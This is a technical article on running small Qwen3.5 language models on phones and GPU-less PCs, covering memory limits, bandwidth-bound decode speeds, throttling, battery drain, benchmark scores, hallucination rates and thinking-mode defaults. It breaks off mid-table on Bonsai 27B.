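| Memory | Phone or tablet | PC without a separate graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | 0.8B, or 2B with other apps closed | 0.8B, with a lightweight system |
| 6 GB | 2B, including images | 2B |
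| 8 GB | 4B on an iPhone; 2B is safer on Android | 4B |
| 12 GB | 4B at up to 8 bits; 9B on some iPads | 9B |

The entries for small phones are the least certain. An app on the 8 GB iPad could originally use about 75% of the memory, and the figures for a 3 GB iPad in the same thread work out to about 60%. If the limit on a 4 GB iPhone is also between 60% and 75%, an app can use 2.4 to 3 GB. The 2B model with its vision encoder needs about 2 GB, so Vanta's choice of it for 4 GB phones looks reasonable.

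By the same estimate, a 6 GB iPhone allows 3.6 to 4.5 GB. The text-only 4B needs 3.2 GB and might run, but long chats or images could push it over the limit. apexlearn lists 2.5 GB for its 4-bit 4B on an iPhone, which leaves almost nothing for the conversation because the model file alone is 2.4 GB.

Phones with 8 GB of memory are still common and include the standard iPhone 17. TechRepublic's *iPhone 17 Siri AI Features Missing* (2026) reports that Apple's most advanced on-device model in iOS 27 requires 12 GB, so the standard iPhone 17 misses two Siri features. The phone should still have room for the 4B model at 4 bits if the app has the higher memory limit and uses a runtime without LiteRT-LM's GPU overhead.

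## Speed, heat and battery use

On recent iPhones, the 2B model generates about 16 to 44 tokens per second and the 4B about 5 to 19, depending mostly on the bit width and the runtime. Reading 240 words a minute is about 5 tokens per second, so even the slowest of these speeds roughly keeps up with an adult reading at that pace. Long prompts, thinking mode and heat add to the wait. In tests of an older 1.5-billion-parameter model, one phone lost 15% of its peak speed during continuous use and another lost 41%. Nobody seems to have published measurements of heat or battery drain for Qwen3.5 on a phone.

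### Why prefill and decode run at different speeds

For each token, the processor multiplies nearly every weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, or two operations per weight. The weights don't fit in the small, fast memory inside the chip, so the processor has to fetch them from main memory first.

In prefill, the runtime already has the whole prompt, so the processor can fetch a block of weights once and apply it to hundreds of tokens. Arithmetic takes up most of the time. In decode, each token depends on the one before, so the processor has to fetch every weight again for each token. Decode speed therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second.

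Mirai's figures for the 4-bit 2B model on the A18 Pro fit this explanation. The chip processes 429 prompt tokens per second. Each needs about 2.75 billion operations, because the model skips the final scoring of the vocabulary for prompt tokens, so the total is 1.2 trillion operations per second. The chip generates 44 answer tokens per second at about 3.8 billion operations each, which comes to 0.17 trillion per second. Because it does a seventh as much arithmetic per second when generating an answer as when reading the prompt, arithmetic is very unlikely to be what limits decode speed.

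A user's test of the 0.8B model on an M5 Mac, posted on oMLX's community benchmarks page, is consistent with this. One conversation ran at 134 tokens per second, while eight at once produced a total of 516 per second because each time the weights were read from memory, they served all eight. Someone running a single chat on a phone doesn't get this benefit.

*LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split but names access to the KV cache as the limit on decode. With Qwen2.5-1.5B at 4 bits on the iPhone, the cache reached only about 31 MB while the weights took nearly 0.9 GB, so in short chats the weights affect decode speed far more than the cache does.

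### The bandwidth ceiling on an A18 Pro

The limit on decode speed is:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Apple's *MacBook Neo Technical Specifications* give a bandwidth of 60 GB/s for the A18 Pro, which is also the chip in the iPhone 16 Pro. Mirai's format uses 4.625 bits per weight, at least in the 9B. If the 2B is the same, its 1.88 billion text weights take 1.09 GB:

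60 GB/s ÷ 1.09 GB = 55 tokens per second

Mirai measured 44 tokens per second, or 80% of the ceiling. In a short chat, the cache and the DeltaNet state add about 50 MB of reading and writing per token, which lowers the ceiling to about 53. The 4B's weights take 2.43 GB, and its ceiling is 25 tokens per second. Mirai measured 19, or 77%. Mirai doesn't name the device or the prompt length for either measurement, so the chip may have been in a phone or a laptop.

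The formula also gives a quick check on reported speeds. Anyone who reports 80 tokens per second for a 4-bit 2B model on an iPhone 16 Pro has probably quoted the prefill speed, used a smaller model or relied on multi-token prediction.

### Measured speeds on iPhones

The last column is decode speed multiplied by the size of the weights, an estimate of how fast each runtime reads them. Speeds are in tokens per second.

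| Model | Chip or phone | Bits and runtime | Prompt length | Prefill | Decode | Weights read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | iPhone 17 Pro, CPU | 8-bit, LiteRT-LM | not given | not given | 33.4 | 33 GB/s |
| 0.8B | iPhone 17 Pro, CPU | ExecuTorch, earlier build | not given | not given | 10.5 | unknown |
| 2B | A18 Pro | 4-bit, Mirai | not given | 429 | 44 | 48 GB/s |
| 2B | iPhone 17 Pro, GPU | 8-bit, Core AI | not given | 30 | 28–30 | 54–58 GB/s |
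| 2B | iPhone 17 Pro, GPU | 8-bit, LiteRT-LM | 138 tokens | 238 | 24.3 | 48 GB/s |
| 2B | iPhone 17 Pro, CPU | 8-bit, LiteRT-LM | 138 tokens | 207 | 16.2 | 32 GB/s |
| 4B | A18 Pro | 4-bit, Mirai | not given | 152 | 19 | 46 GB/s |
| 4B | iPhone 17 Pro, GPU | 8-bit, LiteRT-LM | 138 tokens | 87 | 9.3 | 38 GB/s |
| 4B | iPhone 17 Pro, CPU | 8-bit, LiteRT-LM | 138 tokens | 24 | 5.4 | 22 GB/s |

The older chip is faster here because Mirai's files use just over half as many bits per weight as LiteRT-LM's. For the 2B model, Mirai and LiteRT-LM's GPU version both read about 48 GB of weights per second, so the difference in bits per weight explains nearly all of the gap between 44 and 24.3 tokens per second.

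The hardware site Notebookcheck lists the iPhone 17 Pro's memory bandwidth as up to 75.8 GB/s, which allows at most 38 tokens per second for the 8-bit 2B model. LiteRT-LM reaches only 63% of that, and its unfinished support for 16-bit activations is probably one reason.

LiteRT-LM reads the weights even more slowly on the CPU. According to litert-community, the 0.8B model's DeltaNet update runs on general-purpose operations and could clearly be made faster.

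The 4B processes the prompt nearly nine times more slowly than the 2B on the phone's CPU, which seems odd because it has only 2.2 times as many weights. On an M4 Max Mac with a 256-token prompt, the same two files differ in speed by a factor of 2.4. The 4B file has fewer prepared prompt lengths, so the phone may have padded the 138-token prompt considerably, and it may also have been loading weights from storage for the first time. litert-community measured a wait of 6.9 seconds for the 4B's first token on the CPU and 1.9 seconds on the GPU. For the 2B, the wait was under 0.8 seconds on either.

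mlboydaisuke's two Core AI conversions of the 2B show that a bigger file can be faster. In the 2.4 GB version, the vocabulary table is at 16 bits and accounts for about 1.0 GB of the 2.4 GB that the phone reads per token. It writes 19–21 tokens per second. The 2.9 GB version adds a separate 8-bit table for choosing the next token. The phone then needs only one row of the original table per token, so it reads about 1.9 GB and writes 28–30 tokens per second. The ceiling formula predicts a gain of about 25%, close to the 27% that mlboydaisuke measured on a Mac. The iPhone gained around 45%, so the 16-bit table must have slowed it down in some other way too.

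Among the 8-bit versions of the 2B, Core AI has the fastest decode but the slowest prefill. Its prefill is slow because this conversion processes the prompt one token at a time. A 1,000-token prompt would take 33 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds at Mirai's rate. For summarising long texts, prefill is the first speed to compare.

mlboydaisuke's ExecuTorch result for the 0.8B predates a change to one setting, which doubled the 2B's speed from 8.2 to 16.6 tokens per second in a comparison on a Mac. If the phone gained as much, the 0.8B would reach about 20. On an otherwise idle Mac, the 2B later ran at 33 tokens per second and the 4B at 19, which also shows how much other programs can slow a model down.

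The first launch takes longer than you would expect from these figures. LiteRT-LM took about a minute to prepare either the 2B or the 4B model for the iPhone's GPU, and 22 seconds to load the 0.8B model on the CPU. Core AI took 22 seconds the first time and about 6 seconds after that.

### Android phones

litert-community has no Android speeds for Qwen3.5, so measurements of similar-sized models have to stand in. Software Mansion's *Inference Time*, documentation for a toolkit that runs models in phone apps, includes Meta's Llama 3.2 at 4 bits in ExecuTorch, on the CPU.

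| Phone | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| OnePlus 12 | 48.2 | 19.4 |
| iPhone 16 Pro | 40.6 | 17.2 |
| Samsung Galaxy S24 | 40.3 | 16.2 |
| iPhone 13 Pro | 16.7 | 8.2 |
| iPhone SE (3rd generation) | 16.5 | not enough memory |

The Android phones keep up with the iPhone 16 Pro on this test. The 1B model has about 1.2 billion weights and the 3B about 3.2 billion, and the 3B is slower by almost exactly that ratio. If Qwen3.5 scales the same way, the 2B would run at about 27 tokens per second on the Galaxy S24 and 32 on the OnePlus 12, and the 4B at about 12 and 15 on the same phones.

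Those estimates assume that the runtime handles DeltaNet layers as well as Llama's ordinary attention, which it probably doesn't yet. The 0.8B model runs at 10.5 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro, about a quarter of the speed of the larger Llama 1B on the previous year's phone.

An Android phone's GPU isn't necessarily faster than its CPU. Tummalapalli and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on a Galaxy S24 Ultra's GPU with another runtime, MLC-LLM, and got about 10 tokens per second after the first few answers. The OnePlus 12 has the same chip, and its CPU ran the Llama 3B nearly twice as fast. The S24 Ultra also took 91 seconds to read a prompt of about 270 tokens. Tummalapalli and colleagues attribute this to the runtime and their choice to process the prompt in chunks of 128 tokens, but three chunks hardly explain a delay that long, so the runtime is probably the main cause. litert-community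 also warns that cheap Android GPUs generate text no faster than the CPU. If an Android app offers both CPU and GPU modes, it makes sense to try each.

### PCs with 8 GB and no graphics card

Nobody seems to have published Qwen3.5 speeds for an ordinary 8 GB Windows laptop. The closest measurements are Mirai's for Apple's M1 and M2 chips, because Apple sold many of those laptops with 8 GB of memory. The table therefore gives calculated maximum speeds for two common set-ups. DDR4-3200 memory moves 25.6 GB/s per channel, and a laptop with a single memory module usually uses only one channel.

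| Computer | 2B, 4-bit | 4B, 4-bit | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M1 | 41 | 21 | measured, Mirai |
| Apple M2 | 69 | 32 | measured, Mirai |
| Windows laptop, two channels of DDR4-3200 | 40 | 18 | ceiling |
| Windows laptop, one channel of DDR4-3200 | 20 | 9 | ceiling |

If llama.cpp reaches 50% to 80% of the ceiling, as the better iPhone runtimes do, the 4B model would generate 9 to 15 tokens per second with two memory channels and about 5 to 7 with one. Adding a second memory module could nearly double the speed and would also give the model more memory.

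A graphics card is much faster, but bit width matters less there. On an RTX 5070, Hob-forge got 138 tokens per second from the 4B at Q4_K_M and 102 at Q8_0, although the Q8_0 file is 66% larger. At Q4_K_M, Q5_K_M, Q6_K and Q8_0, each token takes a fixed time of about 3.4 milliseconds plus 1.4 milliseconds for each gigabyte of weights. On slower memory, the part that depends on file size takes up nearly all the time. The IQ4_XS file is an exception. It runs at 45 tokens per second instead of the more than 140 expected from its size, presumably because unpacking its weights takes so much computation.

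A long conversation slows any of these machines because the processor has to read the KV cache as well as the weights. In the oMLX test, the 0.8B's decode speed fell from 134 tokens per second with 1,000 tokens of context to 105 with 8,000 and 54 with 32,000. It was 61 with 64,000, so single runs like these are noisy. For the 4-bit 2B on an A18 Pro, the ceiling on decode speed falls from 53 tokens per second in a short chat to 39 with 32,768 tokens of context.

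### Does multi-token prediction help on a phone?

The speed ceiling assumes that the processor reads the weights once for each token. Multi-token prediction tries to produce more than one token per reading. A small extra module included with each Qwen3.5 model predicts one or more tokens ahead, and the main model checks the predictions in a single pass. If the first prediction is correct, that pass yields two tokens. The runtime discards wrong predictions, so the method affects speed but not quality.

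OptIQ's *Getting MTP to actually work on Apple Silicon*, from the developer of mlx-optiq, reports tests on a Mac with an M4 Pro chip and 24 GB of memory. The middle columns are for greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token.

| Model | Normal speed | With one guess per pass | Speed-up | Speed-up with Qwen's sampling settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 29.2 | 35.0 | 1.20× | 1.09× |
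| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.5 | 25.8 | 1.32× | 1.17× |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6.0 | 8.4 | 1.40× | 1.30× |

The benefit is smaller for smaller models. One likely reason is that each guess requires scoring the whole vocabulary again. The vocabulary table makes up 15% of the 4B's text weights and 27% of the 2B's, so if this is the reason, the 2B would gain even less than the 4B.

Speed fell as the number of guesses per pass rose. With the 9B, two guesses gave a speed-up of 1.19×, but three or four made it slower than using none. According to OptIQ, this is because checking extra tokens takes noticeable time on Apple's chips but almost none on Nvidia's server chips, which have computing power to spare during decode. Qwen's suggested server settings use two or more guesses, so they are a poor choice for an iPhone app.

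The feature is also missing from many model files for phones. litert-community dropped the module from all three of its conversions. llama.cpp added support in May 2026, and bayesiansapien's *MTP support merged into llama.cpp* (2026) reports tests, but with much larger models on an AMD Strix Halo computer. The 27B's decode speed rose from 7.6 to 18.0 tokens per second. A five-turn chat with a long context took only 22% less time overall, because faster decoding doesn't reduce the time spent reading the prompt.

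Google has shown that the method can work on phones. Cohen and Ramanovich (2026), in *Accelerating Gemini Nano models on Pixel with frozen Multi-Token Prediction*, describe how Google added such a module to Gemini Nano, the model built into its Pixel 9 and 10 phones. The module correctly predicts nearly two extra tokens per pass on average in features such as notification summaries. They report speed-ups of 50% or more on some tasks compared with using a separate guessing model. They also report lower energy use but give no figure. However, Google rewrote its phone software for this, and short summaries are easier to predict than open-ended chat.

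Nobody seems to have measured it for Qwen3.5 on a phone. With Qwen's own sampling settings, even the 4B model gained only 9% on a Mac, so phone users lose little by choosing a file without it.

### How much a phone slows down when it gets hot

A phone has no fan, and when its chip reaches its temperature limit, the system lowers the clock speed, which slows the model. litert-community started its tests on a cool phone and ran each only once, so the speeds it reports apply to roughly the first answer of a session.

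Tummalapalli and colleagues ran the most useful test of longer sessions. They had a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-1.5B write the same essay 20 times, with a one-second pause between answers, in a room at about 22 °C. On an iPhone 16 Pro running MLX, each answer was 819 tokens long.

| Answers | State reported by iOS | Average tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Normal | 36.8 |
| 3–16 | Warm | 25.0 |
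| 17–20 | Hot | 23.7 |

The first answer ran at 40.5 tokens per second, so the final speed was 41% lower. Most of the slowdown came early. The first two answers together took about 45 seconds, roughly as long as the demonstrations that spread the news about Qwen3.5 in March. If the 2B model slowed by the same proportion on that phone, Mirai's 44 tokens per second would drop to about 26.

The Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed down less, from a peak of 12.2 to about 10.4 tokens per second, with its GPU at 61–69 °C. But its test conditions were easier, because the screen was off and small prompt chunks kept the peak load down. In earlier runs without those restrictions, Android cut the GPU's speed to its minimum. Each phone's result comes from a single device.

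A phone recovers fairly quickly if the user leaves it alone. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) measured training on an iPhone, which is heavier work than chat. The phone lost about half its speed, mostly within minutes, and regained it after a few minutes of rest. iOS took 26 minutes to report a normal temperature again, more than four times as long as the speed took to recover, so an app that waits for that report waits longer than necessary. Short pauses helped less. Each second of pause saved about half a second of computing, and after a two-minute rest the phone slowed down again within minutes. Someone who reads each answer before asking the next question should see some slowdown, but less than in a test without real breaks.

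Long sessions can also fail for reasons other than heat. In *HybridInfer* (2026), a phone with a Qualcomm Adreno GPU crashed or closed the app after about 4 to 12 questions in a row. Based on the crash logs, the likely causes were the MLC-LLM runtime and the GPU driver, and the same faults occurred when the phone was cool. This is probably weak evidence about apps based on llama.cpp or MLX, but it is another reason to try the CPU on Android.

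### What thinking mode costs in time

Qwen recommends allowing 32,768 tokens of output for most questions and 81,920 for very hard ones, such as competition maths. Many answers will stop well before these limits, but the 2B's thinking loops can run all the way to them.

The table uses Mirai's speeds for the A18 Pro. The "hot" columns assume the 41% slowdown from the iPhone test.

| Tokens written | 2B, cool | 2B, hot | 4B, cool | 4B, hot |
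|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7 s | 12 s | 16 s | 27 s |
| 32,768 | 12 min | 21 min | 29 min | 49 min |
| 81,920 | 31 min | 53 min | 72 min | 2 h 3 min |

The hot columns are more realistic for anything longer than about a minute, but they are still a little optimistic because they don't account for the growing cache. None of this applies to litert-community's files, which have thinking switched off.

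The 4B has thinking turned on by default, so a new user may wait minutes for a reply to a simple question and blame the phone. mlboydaisuke noticed that the 4B reasoned through questions the 2B answered directly, including one about the capital of France. Turning thinking off is usually best for everyday questions on a phone.

### Energy per token

The only published energy measurement for a small Qwen3.5 model appears to be from a PC. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) found that the 4B model used 1.87 joules per token on a consumer graphics card with thinking off and 1.94 with it on. Thinking uses only slightly more energy per token but much more per question, because the model writes many more tokens.

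Phones use much less energy. Tummalapalli and colleagues estimated 0.146 joules per token for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the Galaxy S24 Ultra, based on the battery's current and voltage readings with the screen off. If energy use scales with the number of weights, Qwen3.5-2B would use about 0.18 joules per token and the 4B about 0.41. Such readings aren't very accurate, but these agree with the battery meter. The phone drew about 1.6 watts for some 50 minutes, or 1.3 watt-hours, which is close to 7% of its battery, and the meter fell by 7%. The phone spent about 60% of that time reading prompts, which was very slow, so a better runtime would have used much less energy.

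Hu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?*, found that a prompt token took more energy than an answer token for most of the models they tested on Android phones. With Llama 3.2 1B and two small Qwen2.5 models, it took three to six times as much. In theory, a prompt token should take less, because many prompt tokens share each fetch of the weights. The team used MLC-LLM too, and blames its lack of parallel prompt processing for the result. Their prefill figure also includes fixed start-up work, which adds more energy per token when the prompt is short.

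Prompt wording affected energy use mainly by changing the number of tokens. Aggressive prompts and requests for step-by-step reasoning led to more tokens, while politeness made little difference. Irrelevant details in the question raised the energy per answer token by up to 29% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Asking for a short answer is probably the simplest way to save battery.

### Testing the battery pitch

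On the iPhone 16 Pro, generating the 20 essays (16,380 tokens) took about 11 minutes and used 5% of the battery, a rate of 27% per hour of non-stop writing. iOS gives apps only a rough battery level, so the true drop may have been a percentage point higher or lower.

Scaling this result by the number of weights gives a rough estimate for Qwen3.5 at 4 bits on the same phone:

| Use | 2B | 4B |
|---|---|---|
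| One 300-token answer | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| An hour of chat with 30 such answers | 3% | 8% |
| One answer that uses all 32,768 tokens | 12–13% | 28% |

These figures leave out long prompts, images and the power the screen uses while the owner reads. They could easily be off by a third, but probably not by a factor of three.

By these estimates, VentureBeat's claim about battery life is fair for the occasional short question to the 0.8B or 2B. The claim is much harder to defend for the video summaries VentureBeat mentioned, because video adds many prompt tokens and nobody has measured how much energy they use. Neowin's warning that the 2B would "absolutely chew through" a battery is right about continuous use, which would empty the iPhone in about four hours, but an hour of ordinary chat should use only a few percent of the battery. The size of the model matters less than how much it writes.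 A single runaway answer from the 2B would use about as much charge as four hours of chat.

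## How good the answers are

Of the four sizes, the 4B gives the best answers for the memory it needs. It scores close to the 9B on most of Alibaba's tests, while the 2B falls well behind on tests that require reasoning. The two smallest models come closest to the larger ones at reading text in images. The models are weak on facts. On a set of hard factual questions, the 4B answered 13% correctly and the 9B 15%, and both gave wrong answers to most of the rest instead of declining to answer.

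### The four sizes on Alibaba's tests

Alibaba measured the scores below on the original 16-bit models with thinking mode on. The 0.8B and 2B scores are from the 2B's model card, which Mirai reproduces, and the 4B and 9B scores are from Qwen's model card for the 4B.

| Test | What the model has to do | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | 42.3 | 66.5 | 79.1 | 82.5 |
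| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions with four options | 11.9 | 51.6 | 76.2 | 81.7 |
| IFEval | Follow instructions a program can check, such as a word limit | 44.0 | 78.6 | 89.8 | 91.5 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | Solve problems from a school maths competition | – | 22.9 | 74.0 | 83.2 |
| LongBench v2 | Answer four-option questions about long texts | 26.1 | 38.7 | 50.0 | 55.2 |
| TAU2-Bench | Handle customer-service requests by calling tools | 11.6 | 48.8 | 79.9 | 79.1 |
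| MMLU-ProX | Answer MMLU-Pro questions in 29 languages | 34.6 | 52.3 | 71.5 | 76.3 |

The 4B scores 12.6 points higher than the 2B on MMLU-Pro, while the 9B scores only 3.4 points higher than the 4B. The gap between the 2B and the 4B is much bigger in competition maths, where the 4B scores more than three times as high. On TAU2-Bench, the 4B roughly ties with the 9B, which supports Alibaba's pitch of the 4B as a base for lightweight agents.

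On GPQA, the 0.8B model scores less than half of what random guessing would, probably because it often failed to finish its reasoning or name an option. On LongBench v2, it scores at the level of guessing. Its MMLU-Pro score is well above chance, which is low because most of those questions have ten options.

Alibaba advertises support for 201 languages, but the 2B scores 14 points lower on the multilingual version of MMLU-Pro than on the original, while the 4B drops by less than 8. The gap between the 2B and the 4B is wider in translation. On WMT24++, which covers 55 languages, the four models score 27.2, 45.8, 66.6 and 72.6, from smallest to largest. This is a good reason to choose the 4B for offline translation if it fits on the device.

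Mirai's MMLU-Pro scores for the same weights were somewhat lower, and the 4-bit files people actually use lose a few points more.

### Reading text in images

OCRBench tests how well a model reads text in pictures, such as signs, forms and handwriting. With thinking off, the 0.8B scores 79.1 and the 2B 85.4. The 4B scores 85.0 and the 9B 89.2, so the 2B reads text about as well as a model twice its size. In Qwen's table, two small cloud models from 2025 score lower than the 2B, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano at 75.3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 82.5.

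Small models probably do well here because the answer is in the picture, so they need little stored knowledge or reasoning. The gaps between sizes widen again when a question requires working something out from the page. On CharXiv, which tests reasoning about charts from scientific papers, the four sizes score 41.3, 58.8, 70.8 and 73.0 with thinking on. On MMLongBench-Doc, which covers long documents, they score 33.6, 45.4, 54.2 and 57.7.

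A phone app may not reach these scores on small print, because shrinking a photo to save context also makes the letters harder to read.

### The headline about a 120B model

VentureBeat claimed in its release-day headline that Qwen3.5-9B beats OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. That claim doesn't extend to the 2B and 4B models used in the March iPhone demonstrations.

Qwen's model card lists 22 text tests with scores for both the 9B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the 9B wins 14 of them. It wins narrowly on MMLU-Pro (82.5 to 80.8) and clearly on long documents, but loses on both maths competitions and both programming tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it scores 65.6 against 82.7. The OpenAI model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 5 billion weights per token, so the two differ less in computation than in size.

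The 4B wins just 6 of the same 22 tests. It wins 14 against the smaller gpt-oss-20B, though it again loses on maths competitions and programming. The 2B's card doesn't compare it with gpt-oss-120B, but its 66.5 on MMLU-Pro is 14 points below that model's score.

### Artificial Analysis's tests in March

Artificial Analysis ran all four models with thinking on and published the results three days after the release. It used version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, including ones for science questions, coding, long documents and factual knowledge.

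| Model | Index | Previous generation | Its index | Tokens written during the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 9 | Qwen3 0.6B | 6.5 | about 230 million |
| 2B | 16 | Qwen3 1.7B | 13 (estimate) | about 390 million |
| 4B | 27 | Qwen3 4B 2507 | 18 | about 240 million |
| 9B | 32 | Qwen3 VL 8B | 17 | about 260 million |

The 4B and 9B improved much more over their predecessors than the two smallest did. The older 4B, which has twice as many weights as the new 2B, still beats it by two points, which agrees with Alibaba's own comparison of the two.

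The small models also generate far more text than the large ones. Qwen3.5-27B used 98 million tokens on the same tests, and the 397B flagship used 86 million. The 2B generated about 60% more than the 4B and scored 11 points lower. Thinking loops may account for some of the extra output, though Artificial Analysis doesn't mention them.

Artificial Analysis and Alibaba both ran MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images, so their results can be compared to check Alibaba's scores. Artificial Analysis measured 69.2% for the 9B and 65.4% for the 4B, each 0.9 points below Alibaba's figure. It measured 25.8% for the 0.8B, compared with Alibaba's figure of about 31%. Alibaba's image scores look dependable for the two larger models but may be somewhat too high for the 0.8B.

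### What an 80% hallucination rate means

One part of the index is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. On this test, the 4B had a hallucination rate of 80% and the 9B had 82%. It is easy to read this as four false answers out of every five, but the definition from Artificial Analysis is different:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

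The rate excludes correct answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, describes the rate as the proportion of incorrect guesses when the model doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis kept the same formula when it revised the test in October 2026. The table shows the results per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates and accuracies.

| Per 100 questions | 4B | 9B |
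|---|---|---|
| Right | 13 | 15 |
| Wrong | 70 | 70 |
| Partly right or not attempted | 17 | 15 |
| Hallucination rate | 70 ÷ 87 = 80% | 70 ÷ 85 = 82% |

The test's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that declined every question would score 0. The 4B scored −57 and the 9B scored −56.

The questions are deliberately hard. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Everyday questions, such as what the capital of a large country is, should produce far fewer errors. But the 4B will probably still guess when it lacks the answer, so users can't rely on it to decline, and they can't look up the answer on a phone in airplane mode.

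Knowledge also barely improved between generations, although reasoning got better. Qwen3 4B 2507 answered 12.7% of the questions correctly and Qwen3.5-4B answered 12.8%, while the index rose from 18 to 27. By Alibaba's own figures, the new 2B and 4B both score about 5 points lower than the Qwen3-VL models of the same sizes on SimpleVQA, a test of factual questions about pictures.

Artificial Analysis's March article doesn't give hallucination rates for the 0.8B and 2B models. Alibaba's model cards list the intended uses of both as "prototyping, task-specific fine-tuning, and other research or development purposes", which don't include general question answering. An app that fine-tunes the 2B on examples of one narrow task is closer to these uses than one that relies on it to answer general factual questions.

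### When thinking helps

Alibaba published scores for the two smallest models with thinking both off and on.

| Test | 0.8B off | 0.8B on | 2B off | 2B on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 29.7 | 42.3 | 55.3 | 66.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 52.1 | 44.0 | 61.2 | 78.6 |
| CountBench (counting objects in pictures) | 68.6 | 77.0 | 86.8 | 91.4 |
| OCRBench (reading text in pictures) | 79.1 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 84.5 |
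| OmniDocBench (converting document pages to text) | 70.6 | 61.0 | 80.9 | 79.8 |

Thinking helps the 2B answer exam questions, follow instructions and count. It makes the 2B slightly worse, and the 0.8B clearly worse, at extracting text from images, so there is no reason to wait for it on that task. It also makes the 0.8B worse at following instructions, perhaps because such a small model strays from them during long reasoning.

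The 2B has thinking off by default, so most phone users get the mode with lower text scores. In that mode it follows instructions less well than the older, smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which scores 68.2 on IFEval. With thinking on, the 2B leads by 6 points.

Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 2B (Non-reasoning)* lists an Intelligence Index of 14.7 for the 2B model with thinking off. Dataconomy doesn't specify the version of the index, but if it is the same one as in March, thinking adds only about one point. Alibaba's tests suggest a bigger benefit.

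The higher scores also depend on allowing very long outputs. Mirai allowed up to 81,920 tokens in its MMLU-Pro test, and an answer that long would take half an hour or more on a phone. An app that stops the model after a few thousand tokens will cut off some of the reasoning behind those scores.

Qwen's model card doesn't list text scores for Qwen3.5-4B with thinking off. The older Qwen3-4B-2507 scores 69.6 on MMLU-Pro without thinking, which is higher than Qwen3.5-2B scores with thinking on. Qwen3.5-4B probably does at least as well as the older model without thinking. If so, on phones that can hold it, it will usually give better answers than the 2B does with thinking on, and give them sooner.

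### Does the 4B think by default?

Qwen's model card for the 4B lists thinking mode as on by default, but Unsloth's guide lists it as off by default for all four small sizes.

Whether a model thinks by default depends on its chat template, a short script stored with the model that converts a conversation into the text format used in training. When thinking is on, the template ends the prompt with a marker that opens a block of reasoning, and the model continues from there. When thinking is off, the template also closes the block immediately, so the model goes directly to the answer. The `enable_thinking` option switches between the two, and each template sets a default for it.

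Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, documentation for a training library, describes two Qwen3.5 templates that differ only in whether thinking is on by default. It is on for the 4B and larger models and off for the 2B and smaller ones. TerminatorPower describes the same defaults for the 2B and 4B. Qwen's card is therefore right about the defaults in Qwen's own files.

Unsloth is apparently right about its own files too. In the discussion on Unsloth's download page for the 9B, a user quotes a line from the template that turns thinking on only if the option is set to true, which reverses Qwen's default. Unsloth gives the same instructions for the 4B, so its 4B files very probably behave the same way.

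The answer therefore depends on who made the file. Qwen's 4B thinks unless the user or app turns thinking off, and so does any conversion that keeps Qwen's template. Unsloth's GGUF of the 4B answers directly unless someone turns thinking on. Ollama seems to follow Qwen. AI Productivity's *Qwen3.5 4B Overthinks Simple Prompts, Frustrating Local AI Users* describes complaints from people running the 4B in Ollama, where it wrote hundreds of tokens of reasoning for prompts as simple as a greeting. (The article blames a default across the whole family, which is wrong for the 0.8B and 2B.)

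Some apps make the question irrelevant. Vanta sets the option itself every time. Unsloth Studio, a desktop program, has a switch, and LM Studio, another one, may need a small extra file before its switch appears. With llama.cpp's server, the user adds this to the start command:

`--chat-template-kwargs '{"enable_thinking":false}'`

Users in the Unsloth discussion got an error from this option on Windows, where the inner quotation marks need a backslash before them. Qwen3.5 does not officially support typing "/think" or "/nothink" in a message, which worked with Qwen3.

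### Thinking loops

Alibaba warns that the 2B model can get stuck in thinking loops even with the recommended settings, so it advises developers to tune those settings for their own use.

The most relevant setting is the presence penalty, which makes the model less likely to pick tokens it has already used. For text in thinking mode, Qwen recommends 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 2. Higher values reduce repetition but can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse. Unsloth notes that the penalty is off by default. For the 2B, Qwen recommends keeping it off (0) when the model thinks about images or precise coding tasks.

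The 9B can loop too, like the 2B. One user in the Unsloth discussion couldn't stop loops in a 6-bit file of the 9B in LM Studio, whatever settings they tried. Qwen's recommended values helped someone else, but LM Studio had no control for the presence penalty until a later beta version. Another workaround combined a mild repetition penalty with an instruction to avoid loops and finish with a complete answer. It shortened the reasoning, but the user who suggested it suspected the model might do better with thinking turned off.

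The simplest way to avoid long reasoning from the 2B on a phone is to leave thinking off. With thinking on, it helps to limit the length of answers if the app allows it. Qwen also tells developers to leave old reasoning out of the conversation history, so it doesn't keep taking up context in apps that follow this advice.

### What the same memory buys in December 2026

Bonsai 27B is the most ambitious newer option for a phone. PrismML made its two versions from Qwen3.6 27B, which needs about 18 GB even in a good 4-bit version. In the 3.9 GB version, each weight is −1 or +1, multiplied by a scale shared by a group of weights, for an average of 1.125 bits per weight. The 5.9 GB version also allows zero and uses 1.71 bits per weight.

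PrismML tested both on 15 benchmarks with thinking on.

| Average score | Qwen3.6 27B | Bonsai, 5.9 GB | Bonsai, 3.9 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
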